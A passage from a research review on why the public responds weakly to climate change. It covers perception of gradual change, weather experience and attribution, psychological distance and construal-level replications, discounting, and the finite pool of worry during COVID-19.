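Among the 766 people in the final sample, those who saw the lake data rated the impact 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. This is a moderate difference, about 0.4 standard deviations. The lake group also thought the town's temperature had changed more (7.3 versus 6.6), although only the temperature group had seen temperature data. The effect on perceived impact appeared again in a replication with 440 people, and in a test with 301 people in which the temperature graph included a trend line.

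Liu and colleagues think an illusion of sudden change is part of the explanation. In another experiment, the underlying trend in every graph was gradual, but 73% of people who saw lake data reported a point where the pattern clearly shifted, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. A statistical model used to estimate the most likely point of change also tended to find sharper breaks in the lake data. In the model, a small rise in temperature could count as ordinary variation, while a run of winters without ice looked more like an abrupt change.

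People who reported a sudden shift also gave higher impact ratings, but this does not prove that seeing a shift caused the higher ratings. Emotion may explain some of the effect, since losing a skating season is sadder than seeing a higher average temperature. When Liu and colleagues relabelled the yes-or-no data as winters above or below 29°F, the less emotional wording reduced the perceived impact when the trend was unclear, but made little difference when it was obvious.

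Liu and colleagues also used records from five real lakes, and the gap was slightly larger (7.76 versus 6.71). This comparison is less clean than the fictional one. They chose the lakes with the strongest freezing trends, so the matching temperature records may have shown weaker ones.

In all these experiments, people saw 80 years of data at once and answered immediately. A resident sees one winter at a time, and what she considers normal may shift between winters. If people judge lakes as they seem to judge temperatures, several winters of open water could be enough to make a frozen lake seem unusual. The ratings also measure how much people think a town has changed. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the lake graphs made people worry more about their own future or demand action.

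### Does noticing lead to alarm?

If people are calm because they do not notice climate change, those who live through its effects should become more alarmed. Studies that ask people about their own experience seem to support this. Howe and colleagues reviewed 32 such papers, and 27 found that people who reported unusual weather or the effects of warming were also more likely to believe in climate change or be concerned about it. More recently, Fabian Dablander analysed surveys of more than 128,000 people in 142 countries. Those who said they had experienced a climate-related hazard in the past five years were more likely to call climate change a very serious threat, according to AlphaGalileo's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide*.

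But beliefs also affect what people say they have experienced. According to survey estimates for 2008 to 2018 on Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, 53% of Democrats in Wyoming said they had personally experienced the effects of global warming, compared with 14% of Republicans there. Both groups lived in the same state, so differences in the weather are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Answering yes also means attributing the experience to global warming, so a rancher who remembers a drought as clearly as his neighbour but thinks droughts are natural would truthfully answer no.

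Prior beliefs can even lead people to see cold weather as a sign of climate change. After an unusually cold spell in Britain, three times as many people saw it as evidence for climate change as saw it as evidence against. How sceptical people already were predicted how they interpreted the cold.

Studies that use weather records instead of memories avoid some of these problems, and they find smaller and less consistent effects. In the largest American study that Howe and colleagues reviewed, which covered 348,500 people between 1999 and 2017, worry about climate change was slightly higher where average annual temperatures were higher. Studies that tracked changes in opinion over time generally found little or no effect. None of the 73 papers in the review measured actual changes in behaviour.

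Newer studies also tend to find weak or temporary effects. Gärtner and Schoen (2021) matched surveys of up to 18,010 German voters with data from 514 weather stations and found that unusual local weather did not make people more aware of climate change as a political problem. In Britain, *Come Rain or Shine* (Sansone, 2026) found that extreme heat raised concern by about 3% of its average level, but the increase faded within two to three months. Sustained exposure over several years lowered concern, which is roughly what we would expect if people's baseline for normal weather shifts.

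There is also little evidence that disasters affect public opinion more than heat does. Magnus Bergquist and his colleagues measured attitudes before and after Hurricane Helene, an extremely severe American storm. According to idw, a German science news service, concern about climate change did not rise, even among people exposed to the hurricane, and support for climate policy was stable. UNSW's *Study shows disaster can sway votes but won't deliver climate action* (2026) describes how researchers compared disaster-hit postcodes with similar unaffected ones. They found that a disaster shortly before polling day could shift votes slightly, but they found no association after about four months.

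Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers define unusual weather. According to University at Buffalo's *How to Prove Anything with the Weather* (2026), some research found that heat waves did not change climate attitudes, but the choice of definition makes any claim about this difficult to establish. A week at 33°C could count as extreme compared with the 1980s and ordinary compared with the past five years. If researchers compare it with the 1980s and the public compares it with recent years, a study may count people as exposed to unusual weather when they noticed nothing unusual.

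Comparing exposed and unexposed people can also hide an effect that reaches both groups through the news. *Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern* covers 2,481 media outlets in 22 European countries and finds that unusually high temperatures increase media attention to climate change. Someone in a cool region who reads about a heat wave elsewhere may become more concerned too. If so, comparing the two regions would show little difference, even though the heat wave had raised concern in both.

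### The event and its explanation

A family whose house floods learns that the house is at risk of flooding. Whether the flood also makes them more worried about climate change depends on whether they think climate change contributed to it. Researchers call this judgment subjective attribution.

In *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) examined exposure and attribution separately, using a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. They used a risk model to estimate the share of each country's population exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather in an average year over the past few decades. They asked respondents how much they thought climate change had increased the impact of such events in their country, and how much they supported five climate policies.

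Exposure to five of the seven hazards, including floods and heat waves, did not predict support for climate policies. People in countries with more exposure to wildfires were more supportive, and people in countries with more exposure to heavy rain were less supportive. Both links disappeared when the researchers controlled for countries' size and average belief in climate change. People who blamed climate change for extreme weather were consistently more supportive of climate policies.

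Being flooded could still affect a person, despite the weak result for exposure. Cologna and colleagues knew which countries their participants lived in, but not whether any of them had been through a disaster. Almost everyone had lived through heat waves and heavy rain, which left little difference between countries for the analysis to detect. An average over decades could also miss short-lived changes like the one Sansone found.

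The result for attribution has the opposite weakness, because it may partly reflect what people already believed. Someone already convinced that climate change is dangerous will tend to blame it for a storm and to support climate policy, even if the storm didn't change their views. Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that support for climate policy could lead people to attribute extreme weather to climate change.

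If exposure to an extreme event and blaming climate change for it reinforce each other, exposure should increase support for climate action most among people who blame climate change. In a British study in Howe and colleagues' review, flood experience indirectly predicted willingness to act against climate change among people who attributed the floods to it. Cologna and colleagues found the same pattern for heat waves and tropical cyclones. For floods, droughts and wildfires, however, greater exposure went with more support mainly among people who did not strongly blame climate change. Those who did were already supportive, so exposure had less room to increase their support.

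People may also want protection from the hazard itself. Cologna and colleagues suggest that those who face floods, droughts and wildfires might prefer flood defences, irrigation or controlled burning to policies that limit warming. Their survey covered five policies, including carbon taxes and public transport, but no flood defences. If a town demanded a higher river wall after a flood, that would meet this report's definition of alarm, but a survey of support for carbon taxes could miss it.

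## Psychological distance and levels of construal

A popular explanation for weak public alarm is that climate change seems to concern other people, places and times. People who do not notice gradual warming in their own town may still read about melting ice in Greenland or flooded cities in 2100. The explanation draws on a social psychology theory about how people think about distant things. But the theory does not imply what climate communicators often take from it, and its main experiments have replicated poorly.

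### Four kinds of distance

Psychological distance is how far something seems from oneself, here and now. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman distinguish four kinds, which *Climate Change From a Distance* applies to global warming. Temporal distance concerns when an event happens, spatial distance where it happens, social distance whom it happens to, and hypothetical distance whether it happens at all. A heatwave in 2090 is distant in time, and a drought on another continent is distant in space. A flood in the next street may seem socially distant if it hits people one has nothing in common with.

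According to Trope and Liberman's construal-level theory, the further away something seems, on any of the four kinds of distance, the more abstractly people think about it. Someone invited to a wedding a year away will probably think of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, she will think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Abstract thinking tends to be about why people do something, and concrete thinking about how. *Abstract Mindsets Increase Believability of Spatially Distant Online Messages* gives the example of being environmentally friendly, which people can think of as making the world a better place or as taking the bicycle instead of the car.

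The theory's defenders argue that this happens because a thing's abstract features change less with distance than its details do. A year ahead, the guest cannot know the weather or train times, but she can be fairly sure the wedding will be about the couple.

People give more weight to purposes and values when they think abstractly, and more to cost and effort when they think concretely. This may be why people agree in January to help a friend move house in December, then regret it when December comes.

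### Does distance make people think abstractly?

To measure how abstractly people think, researchers usually give them a list of activities and ask them to choose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. Locking a door, for example, is either "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". In a 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing such activities either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect.

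Hundreds of experiments followed. Soderberg and colleagues combined many of them in a 2015 meta-analysis and found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction and on the judgments that are supposed to follow from it. But the typical experiment on abstraction had only about 70 participants, so it could reliably detect only fairly large effects. A 2024 reanalysis corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and estimated the effect of distance on abstraction at near zero.

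Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, reported in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. They repeated two published experiments, one on distance in time and one on distance in space. They found no suitable experiments on the other two kinds of distance, so they adapted the same method to cover them. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that distance made people choose more abstract descriptions.

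| Kind of distance | Near version | Far version | Original effect | New effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow | Doing them next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A new home just outside one's own city | A new home near a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | A person with similar age, education and interests | A person with little in common | No original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% chance of moving | Helping a friend who has a 5% chance of moving | No original | 0.03 |

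Time had an effect in the predicted direction, but it was less than a tenth the size of the original effect. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. A researcher would need almost 5,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The effects of space and likelihood were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

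The result for social distance was opposite to the prediction, apparently because of a flaw in the list. Its abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer than the concrete ones, and people chose nicer descriptions for someone like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect disappeared.

Smaller replications point the same way. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a SIPS conference abstract, describes reruns of 20 randomly selected studies of the theory, with 6,513 participants in total, of which 19 failed to replicate. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) tried twice to repeat experiments on likelihood, with several times as many participants as the originals, and found no effect. McCarthy's *Psychological Distance and Impression Formation*, however, found a small effect in the predicted direction on how people judge a stranger's character.

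*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply to the 78-laboratory study, defends the theory by arguing that many participants were inattentive or were not tested in their native language. It also criticises the translations and argues that some scenarios were confusing or made distance seem only slightly greater.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. About 17% of participants failed a question that checked whether they had understood the instructions, but excluding them barely changed the estimates. The effects also did not vary noticeably between languages or countries. It is harder to rule out that the scenarios were weak. People did rate next year as much further away than tomorrow, but they had been in one of the other experiments, so they were not rating a scenario they had just used. The list of activities also covers only one aspect of abstraction,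 the difference between why and how someone does something.

The reply's reanalysis and new experiment both found that distance in time made people think more abstractly. The larger study also found a small effect of time, so the results are mostly compatible. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, suggests that psychologists should use such results to revise the theory instead of declaring it a success or failure. A revised theory might apply mainly to time. But if the true effect is close to 0.08, it is too small to explain much about how the public responds to climate change.

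### Distance and discounting

Distance in time is easy to confuse with discounting, which means giving an outcome less weight because it comes later. Economists usually discount at a constant yearly rate:

V = D / (1 + r)ᵗ

D is the size of the outcome, r is the discount rate, t is the number of years until it happens, and V is how much it counts today. People may discount because they are impatient, expect their descendants to be richer, or doubt that the damage will happen.

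An event can be psychologically distant without being in the future. A flood happening today on the other side of the world is distant, but there is no future outcome to discount. Discounting also affects how much an outcome matters to people, while construal level is how they picture it. A father could imagine in detail the house his daughter will lose to the sea in 2070 and still be unwilling to pay much to save it. His neighbour could think of 2070 only as "the future of humanity" and care about it as much as about this year.

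Discounting and construal-level theory can make opposite predictions. Suppose a woman is asked to spend a day planting trees. She values the good it would do at 10 and the inconvenience at 12, so she refuses to do it tomorrow. If she discounts everything next year by half, the numbers become 5 and 6, and she refuses to do it then too. But construal-level theory implies that she will think about next year more abstractly, and so give more weight to the purpose of the day relative to the inconvenience. If she halves only the inconvenience, she compares 10 with 6 and agrees. Distance would then make her more willing to act on her values, though that willingness may fade as the day approaches.

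Discounting can cause a similar change of mind when the costs come before the benefits. This happens if people discount hyperbolically, which means that the first few years of delay reduce an outcome's value much more than later years do. A common formula is:

V = A / (1 + kt)

A is the size of the outcome and k measures how steeply a person discounts. Suppose k is 0.25 a year, and insulating a house costs $100 and saves $180 five years later. The saving is worth $80 today, so the owner does not insulate. If she is asked today to commit to insulating in ten years, the cost counts as about $29 and the saving as about $38, so she agrees. Ten years later she faces the original choice and refuses again. With a constant yearly discount rate, she would make the same choice both times. Voters who discount as she does could sincerely support deep cuts in emissions a decade from now, and keep postponing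 them.

### Three claims about climate change

The usual advice to make climate change feel closer relies on three claims:

- Climate change seems distant to most people.
- People who see it as distant are less willing to act.
- Making it seem closer leads people to do more.

Any of these claims could be true without the others, though people often treat them as one idea. Climate change might seem distant without that distance affecting what people do. Or distance might reduce action, but a leaflet about local flooding might do too little to make the problem seem closer.

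Construal-level theory predicts that when people think about something distant, and therefore more abstractly, their values influence them more and practical obstacles less, as with the woman asked to plant trees. A conservationist might support a carbon tax more readily when she thinks about the planet's future than when she thinks about next month's fuel bill, while someone whose strongest value is low taxation might support it less readily. The theory therefore does not imply that distance reduces motivation, because the effect on support depends on people's reasons.

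The failed replications do not refute the three claims either. Even if distance has no effect on abstraction, it could affect motivation in another way, such as through fear. The claims therefore need direct tests on climate change.

### Most people think climate change has arrived

In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the evidence and concluded that most people think climate change is happening now and nearby, which contradicts the claim that it seems distant. They used 27 opinion polls from around the world, according to the psychologist Ben Newell in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*.

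The environmental news site Grist reports that in a 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, nearly 70% said climate change posed a risk to their country in the next 20 years, and 41% called it a very serious threat. As early as 1997, 48% of Americans told Gallup that global warming had already begun.

*The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, a British survey by Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, similarly found that more than half of participants expected to see the effects of climate change where they lived. Fewer thought it would mainly affect developing countries. Anne van Valkengoed told Grist that other writers often cite the survey as if it had found the opposite.

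The polls are consistent with a weaker version of the claim. A person can believe that climate change threatens her country within 20 years and still feel it has little to do with her own life. Psychological distance is a subjective impression, and a question about a whole country measures it only roughly. In Leiserowitz's research, Americans most often pictured melting ice, which fits this weaker version. The polls also don't show how much people discount future damage, because someone who thinks the damage has begun may still give little weight to damage in 2080.

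Climate communicators have nevertheless adopted the stronger version. Van Valkengoed and colleagues examined guides, written for readers ranging from health experts to astronauts, that recommend talking about local impacts. Only 6% of the guides mentioned that the strategy lacked solid evidence. Van Valkengoed thinks the guides could do harm by making people think nobody else considers climate change urgent. Andre and colleagues found that people already underestimate their compatriots' willingness to pay for climate action.

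### Distance and willingness to act

The evidence that distance reduces motivation is mixed. Van Valkengoed and colleagues found that people who see climate change as more distant are not necessarily less active. In some of the studies they reviewed, people who thought it affected faraway places were more willing to support action. This could be because they were concerned for poorer countries, or because people who already care about climate change know more about its effects abroad. These correlations cannot show which explanation is right.

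In *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, Brügger and colleagues argue that, according to construal-level theory, making climate change seem closer should change what people base their decisions on rather than generally make them more willing to act. In two experiments, they had some participants focus on climate change as something near and others as something distant. Those with a near focus relied more on their fear when they judged the risks and decided whether to support action, while those with a distant focus relied more on how sceptical they were about climate change.

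The same message could therefore have opposite effects on different people. A frightened person should become more supportive when climate change seems closer, because her fear counts for more. Someone who doesn't doubt climate change but isn't afraid of it could become less supportive, because her lack of doubt counts for less and she has little fear to replace it. Many people may be in her position if most worry about climate change involves little real fear, as the risk-as-feelings account suggests.

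The evidence for this is incomplete. Brügger and colleagues found that the influence of fear depended on distance only when they used participants' own reports of fear. The pattern did not appear when they tried to create fear experimentally. People who report more fear differ from others in many ways, so something else about them could explain the result. The attempt to frighten participants may also have been too weak.

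### Bringing climate change closer

Many researchers have tested whether making climate change seem closer leads people to do more about it. Van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed 30 such studies, whose outcomes included support for environmental policies, donations and plans to drive less. According to Grist, more than 80% of the studies found no evidence that the strategy worked.

A count like this gives a study with 50 participants the same weight as one with 5,000, and small studies often miss small effects. Still, the count makes a large and reliable effect unlikely. Some of the attempts may also have failed to make climate change seem closer. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues, in *Whose house is on fire*, found that people's sense of distance did not change consistently when messages described effects that were closer in time or involved people closer to them.

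The best evidence for reducing psychological distance comes from *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, which argues that reducing distance is still worthwhile, notes that an intervention designed to do so strengthened belief in climate change more than any other. The intervention that most increased policy support also aimed to reduce distance, by having participants write a letter to a member of a future generation. But the letter might work by reminding people of a duty to their descendants, whether or not it makes the future seem closer.

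The effects were also small. Reducing distance strengthened belief more than any other intervention did, but only by 2.3%, and the letter increased policy support by 2.6%. None of the 11 interventions increased participants' effort on a task that paid for tree planting. Belief was already high in most countries, so a lack of it was not what held back action there.

Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, reporting that reducing distance made people more motivated to exert effort to limit climate change. Reducing distance may therefore increase effort in some tasks and not in others. Even so, working harder on a task in an experiment is much easier than giving up a car, and very different from demanding that a government act.

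### Co-writing a story about one's own future

A leaflet about local flooding gives everyone the same description, without the details of their own street and family that personal experience would include. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to personal experience by having people write stories about their own lives with the help of a language model. Participants answered questions about their circumstances, and the system used their answers to write an opening scene and plan what might happen next. As they wrote, it suggested continuations that they could accept or ignore.

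The researchers tested the system on two policy issues other than climate change. In one experiment, 1,007 Americans wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another, 894 people wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert's story about the issue, and another used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much more the co-written stories changed people's views, in standard deviations.

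| Issue | Compared with | Felt closeness | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Reading an expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Writing about something unrelated | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The stories made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but clearly increased policy support only for satellite security. Support for action therefore does not rise in fixed proportion to how close an issue feels.

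Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage, and people's political ideology predicted their views on it better. The co-written story increased support by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert's story did among participants who knew little about science funding, but the difference was close to zero among those who knew more. The two experiments also measured policy support with different questions, which might explain part of the gap between their results.

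If firm opinions explain the difference, views on climate change should respond more like views on science funding than views on satellite security, since most people have heard about climate change for decades and many have made up their minds. Views on a new or unfamiliar hazard might respond more like those on satellite security.

Focusing on their own lives may also distract people from policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimated that greater closeness raised support for science funding by 0.33 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing, yet total support rose by only 0.10. If the estimate is right, something else about the exercise must have reduced support by about 0.23. The reason may be that some participants, by their own account, became absorbed in their personal predicament and thought less about science funding in general. This resembles Iyengar's finding about personal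 stories and support for welfare. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to different levels of closeness, so the 0.33 estimate may be too high.

Detail could also make a story less believable. Some participants thought a 14-month wait was unrealistic, and one described the satellite attack as "a bit too doomsday to be believable." The most common complaint about the satellite stories was that they were implausible, although these stories changed people's views the most.

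Participants answered the questions immediately after writing, so the experiments cannot show whether the change lasted. Concern soon faded even after real heatwaves in Britain, so the effect of an imagined event may not last either.

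## The finite pool of worry

According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worry, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. The finite pool of attention hypothesis is that attention is limited in the same way. For example, a woman may worry about the climate during a July heatwave but hardly think about it by September, when her mother is ill. Under the first hypothesis, she has less worry to spare for the climate. Under the second, she may be just as worried whenever she thinks of it, but she thinks of it less often. Either hypothesis could help explain why people who say they worry about climate change rank it below prices and healthcare, but the evidence for the two is very different.

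### From bad news to dry weather

The idea of a finite pool of worry comes from research by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer (1991) on how people prefer to time emotional events. They proposed that people have limited resources for coping with such events, and that these resources recover over time. Someone expecting two pieces of bad news should therefore prefer to hear them on different days. Weber later used the idea of a limited capacity for worry to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. She expected worry about immediate problems to displace worry about slow and distant ones.

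This is quite a big step, because if the resources recover within days, they may limit how much a person can cope with in one bad week, but not how many things she worries about over a year.

*The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (Hansen, Marx and Weber, 2004) describes an early test, a small exercise with farmers in the Argentine Pampas. The farmers planned a season's crops for two pieces of land, using only past climate records. They then planned the season again after receiving a forecast of a very dry spring, which is typical of La Niña, a periodic cooling of the tropical Pacific. Each time, 14 farmers rated their worry about four risks on a scale from 0 to 10.

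| Risk | Average worry before the forecast | Average worry after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Prices of seed, fertiliser and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 |

Hansen and colleagues found that worry about politics fell as worry about the climate rose, even though the political situation in the exercise had not changed. They call this "some evidence" of a finite pool of worry. The data do not support a much stronger claim, since the fall was half a point and was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p < 0.10).

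The other rows of the table also count against a fixed pool. Worry about input prices rose by twice as much as worry about the climate, and the four averages together rose from 28.9 to 31.3. Suppose that a person's worries, w, can add up to no more than some limit, K:

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ ≤ K

If the farmers had reached their limit before the forecast, their total worry could not have risen. If they had not reached it, the limit would not have forced them to worry less about politics. A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that the farmers may have worried less about something the questionnaire left out, such as their health. But this reply could explain away almost any result, because no questionnaire covers everything a person worries about.

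The study also had no comparison group of farmers who gave two sets of ratings without seeing a forecast, so worry about politics might have fallen slightly the second time anyway. *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) describes the study as if it had a separate control group, which makes it sound stronger than it was.

Hansen and colleagues also found that farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 before the forecast and −0.47 after it. With only 14 people, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

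### One precaution and then no more

Weber's single-action bias, the tendency to stop after one precaution because it relieves worry, is a related idea. As with the finite pool, worry about a danger falls while the danger itself stays the same. A homeowner with the single-action bias stops thinking about flood insurance because she has bought sandbags, whereas under the finite pool she stops because a new worry, such as losing her job, has displaced it.

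The bias could weaken demands for climate policy if a small private step, such as buying better light bulbs, relieves enough worry. But there is little evidence for the bias. The Argentine farmers also rated how much attention they would give to four kinds of decision: which crops to plant, how to grow them, how to price them, and everything else. If one action relieved enough worry, farmers who planned to give more attention to one kind of decision should have planned to give less to the others. Hansen and colleagues found no sign of this. After the forecast, the farmers expected to pay more attention to pricing (8.4, up from 7.8) and about as much as before to the other three kinds of decision.

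Hansen and colleagues suggest that planning an action does not relieve worry the way carrying it out does. That is plausible, but it means the exercise probably could not have detected the bias. Their only positive evidence is that farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or insure their crops, and the irrigation result depends on very few people, because only 8% of the farmers irrigated.

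### What a new threat should do to old worries

Researchers can use a sudden new threat to test the finite pool of worry against two rival ideas. The first is affect generalisation, in which worry about one danger makes a person more anxious in general, and so more worried about other dangers. Ekinci and Van Lange trace this idea to a 1983 study by Johnson and Tversky, which showed that the perceived risk of one threat could spread to others. The second is independence, in which people judge each danger separately.

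| Hypothesis | When worry about a new virus rises, worry about climate change should |
|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | Fall |
| Affect generalisation | Rise |
| Independence | Stay the same |

Asking people how worried they are about both threats may not settle the question, because some people are more anxious than others about everything, and this can hide a finite pool. For example, two people, Anna and Ben, might rate their worries from 0 to 10 before and during a pandemic.

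| | Climate change, before | The virus, during | Climate change, during |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Anna and Ben both worry less about climate change than they used to, and the fall is larger for Anna, who became more worried about the virus. We would expect this if people have a finite pool of worry. A pollster who interviewed them only during the pandemic would find that Anna worries more than Ben about both threats, and might wrongly conclude that worry spreads from one to the other.

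Interviewing the same people twice keeps differences in temperament from distorting the results, because an anxious person's temperament affects both answers. But a before-and-after comparison doesn't show what caused a change. Researchers also need to know whether climate worry fell most among the people whose worry about a new threat rose most. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, since an event such as losing a job could change both worries at once.

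Much of the older evidence for the finite pool falls short of this. Ekinci and Van Lange cite polls in which the share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, as the financial crisis spread. They acknowledge that a change in politicians' statements could also explain the fall. After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident in Japan, greater anxiety about nuclear accidents coincided with less anxiety about global warming and even about chemical food additives. We would expect this pattern if the pool were finite, but the evidence concerns a single event.

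### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 was a much better test because it arrived suddenly, frightened people almost everywhere and had no obvious connection with the climate. Several teams had also surveyed people about climate change shortly before the pandemic, so they could survey the same people again.

For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Participants answered four questions about how serious climate change was. The average answer to three of them did not change significantly, and the average for the fourth, about how serious it was for participants and their families, fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Participants had also become slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing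 it.

Evensen and colleagues then asked which was the bigger threat to the future, COVID-19 or climate change. For the United Kingdom, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world, 33% chose COVID-19 and 55% chose climate change. Asking about the future probably led more people to choose climate change, because they could be terrified of the virus and still expect it to be over in a few years.

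The 14 months between the two surveys included school climate strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and wildfires in Australia, which could have raised concern enough to offset a drop caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because people who had heard about such events did not change their views more than others did. A bigger limitation is that the researchers asked how serious climate change was, which is closer to belief than to worry. A participant could have felt much less worried and given the same answers.

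Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, asked a Norwegian panel of 7,998 people how worried they were about climate change in January 2020, before anyone had detected the virus in Norway, and again in January 2021. Average worry fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. These averages include people who took part in only one of the two years.

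This no longer looks like even weak support for a finite pool once we consider whose worry fell. In 2021, 2,065 members of the panel also said how worried they were that they or their family would catch the virus. Nobody in Norway had much reason to fear the virus in January 2020, so these answers are a reasonable measure of how much worry about it had risen. They were unrelated to how much the same people's worry about climate change had changed. People born in 1980 or later were about as worried about infection as most older people, yet their worry about climate change did not fall significantly.

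In 2021, people who worried more about infection also worried slightly more about climate change. This may reflect affect generalisation, in which worry about one threat increases worry about others, but the same pattern would appear if some people were more anxious in general.

The finite pool hypothesis could still be consistent with the Norwegian result for two reasons. People worried fairly little about infection, particularly about catching the virus themselves, so this worry may not have used up much of the pool. Gregersen and colleagues also asked only about infection, and many people may have worried more about their jobs or being alone. Both explanations are reasonable, but if a pandemic causes too little worry to fill the pool, the hypothesis will seldom explain anything about ordinary politics.

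*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) followed people through the pandemic instead of comparing two dates. It measured worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. The researchers included Weber, who had done most to popularise the hypothesis. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, lists about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not.

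Sisco and colleagues also reported in the early version that when a person became more worried about COVID-19, they tended to be more worried about climate change. An anxious temperament cannot easily explain this, so it favours affect generalisation. People may have seen the two threats as connected, for example because both are global and scientists warn about both, but Sisco and colleagues found that this accounted for only part of the link. They declared in the early version that "worry begets worry", but concluded more cautiously in the published paper that there is "limited evidence" for a finite pool of worry.

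Some evidence from Twitter does support the idea of a finite pool of worry. Between 2019 and 2021, people posted fewer tweets about climate change when there were more COVID-19 cases and deaths, and their tweets about it contained less fear and anger. Worry may have fallen along with attention, but the mix of people posting may also have changed. If the most anxious users switched to writing about the virus while charities and companies kept posting about the climate, the average climate tweet would become calmer without anyone worrying less.

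### Experiments with frightening news

Surveys cannot rule out every other cause, so Ekinci and Van Lange ran two experiments in Britain in 2021. In the first, 199 people read a gloomy article about COVID-19 and wrote about what worried them most, while 203 read about the history of doors. Everyone then said how much of a possible £10 bonus they would donate to an environmental charity. The finite pool hypothesis predicts smaller donations from the people who read about COVID-19, while affect generalisation predicts larger ones.

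The article made people more anxious. They rated their anxiety at 47 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 for those who read about doors. But the two groups' donations differed by only 5 pence, with a 95% confidence interval from 56 pence less to 65 pence more, and their intentions to help the environment were about the same. The second experiment, with 400 people, tested donations and other help for refugees, and again the article made no difference.

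At face value, these results support independence, but Ekinci and Van Lange measured donations and intentions, not worry about climate change, and worry often changes without changing what people do. After more than a year of the pandemic, the people who read about doors were presumably worried about COVID-19 too, so one more article about it may not have added much worry.

Ekinci and Van Lange also found that people who felt closer to COVID-19, for instance because someone they knew had been ill, gave more to the environmental charity. They suggest this points to affect generalisation. But it is a correlation between people, so it has the weakness that Anna and Ben illustrate, which is that people who feel close to one problem may feel close to most.

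Gregersen and colleagues describe an American experiment by Bostrom and colleagues in which people tended to support policies on whichever threat they were focusing on at the time, COVID-19 or climate change. Bostrom and colleagues interpreted this as evidence of a finite pool of worry. A limit on attention explains it at least as well, because people could have responded this way without becoming less worried about the other threat.

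### Is attention the real limit?

The case for a limit on attention is stronger. Evensen and colleagues examined almost 124 million tweets sent from the United Kingdom. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before March 2020 to 0.064% over the next six months.

A new topic reduces every other topic's share even if people have not lost interest in the other topics, but this effect is far too small to explain the fall in the share for "climate". The word "covid" appeared in about 1.5% of tweets after March 2020. If those tweets had displaced all other topics equally, the share for "climate" would have dropped only to about 0.143%. Even if ten times as many tweets were about the pandemic, counting those that used other words such as "lockdown", it would have dropped only to about 0.123%.

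In the early version of Sisco and colleagues' research, when COVID-19 received more attention on Twitter and in the news, climate change and terrorism received less, but the economy and unemployment also received more. Lockdowns put people out of work, so stories about the virus were often about jobs too. A new threat therefore seems to reduce attention to unrelated issues and increase attention to related ones.

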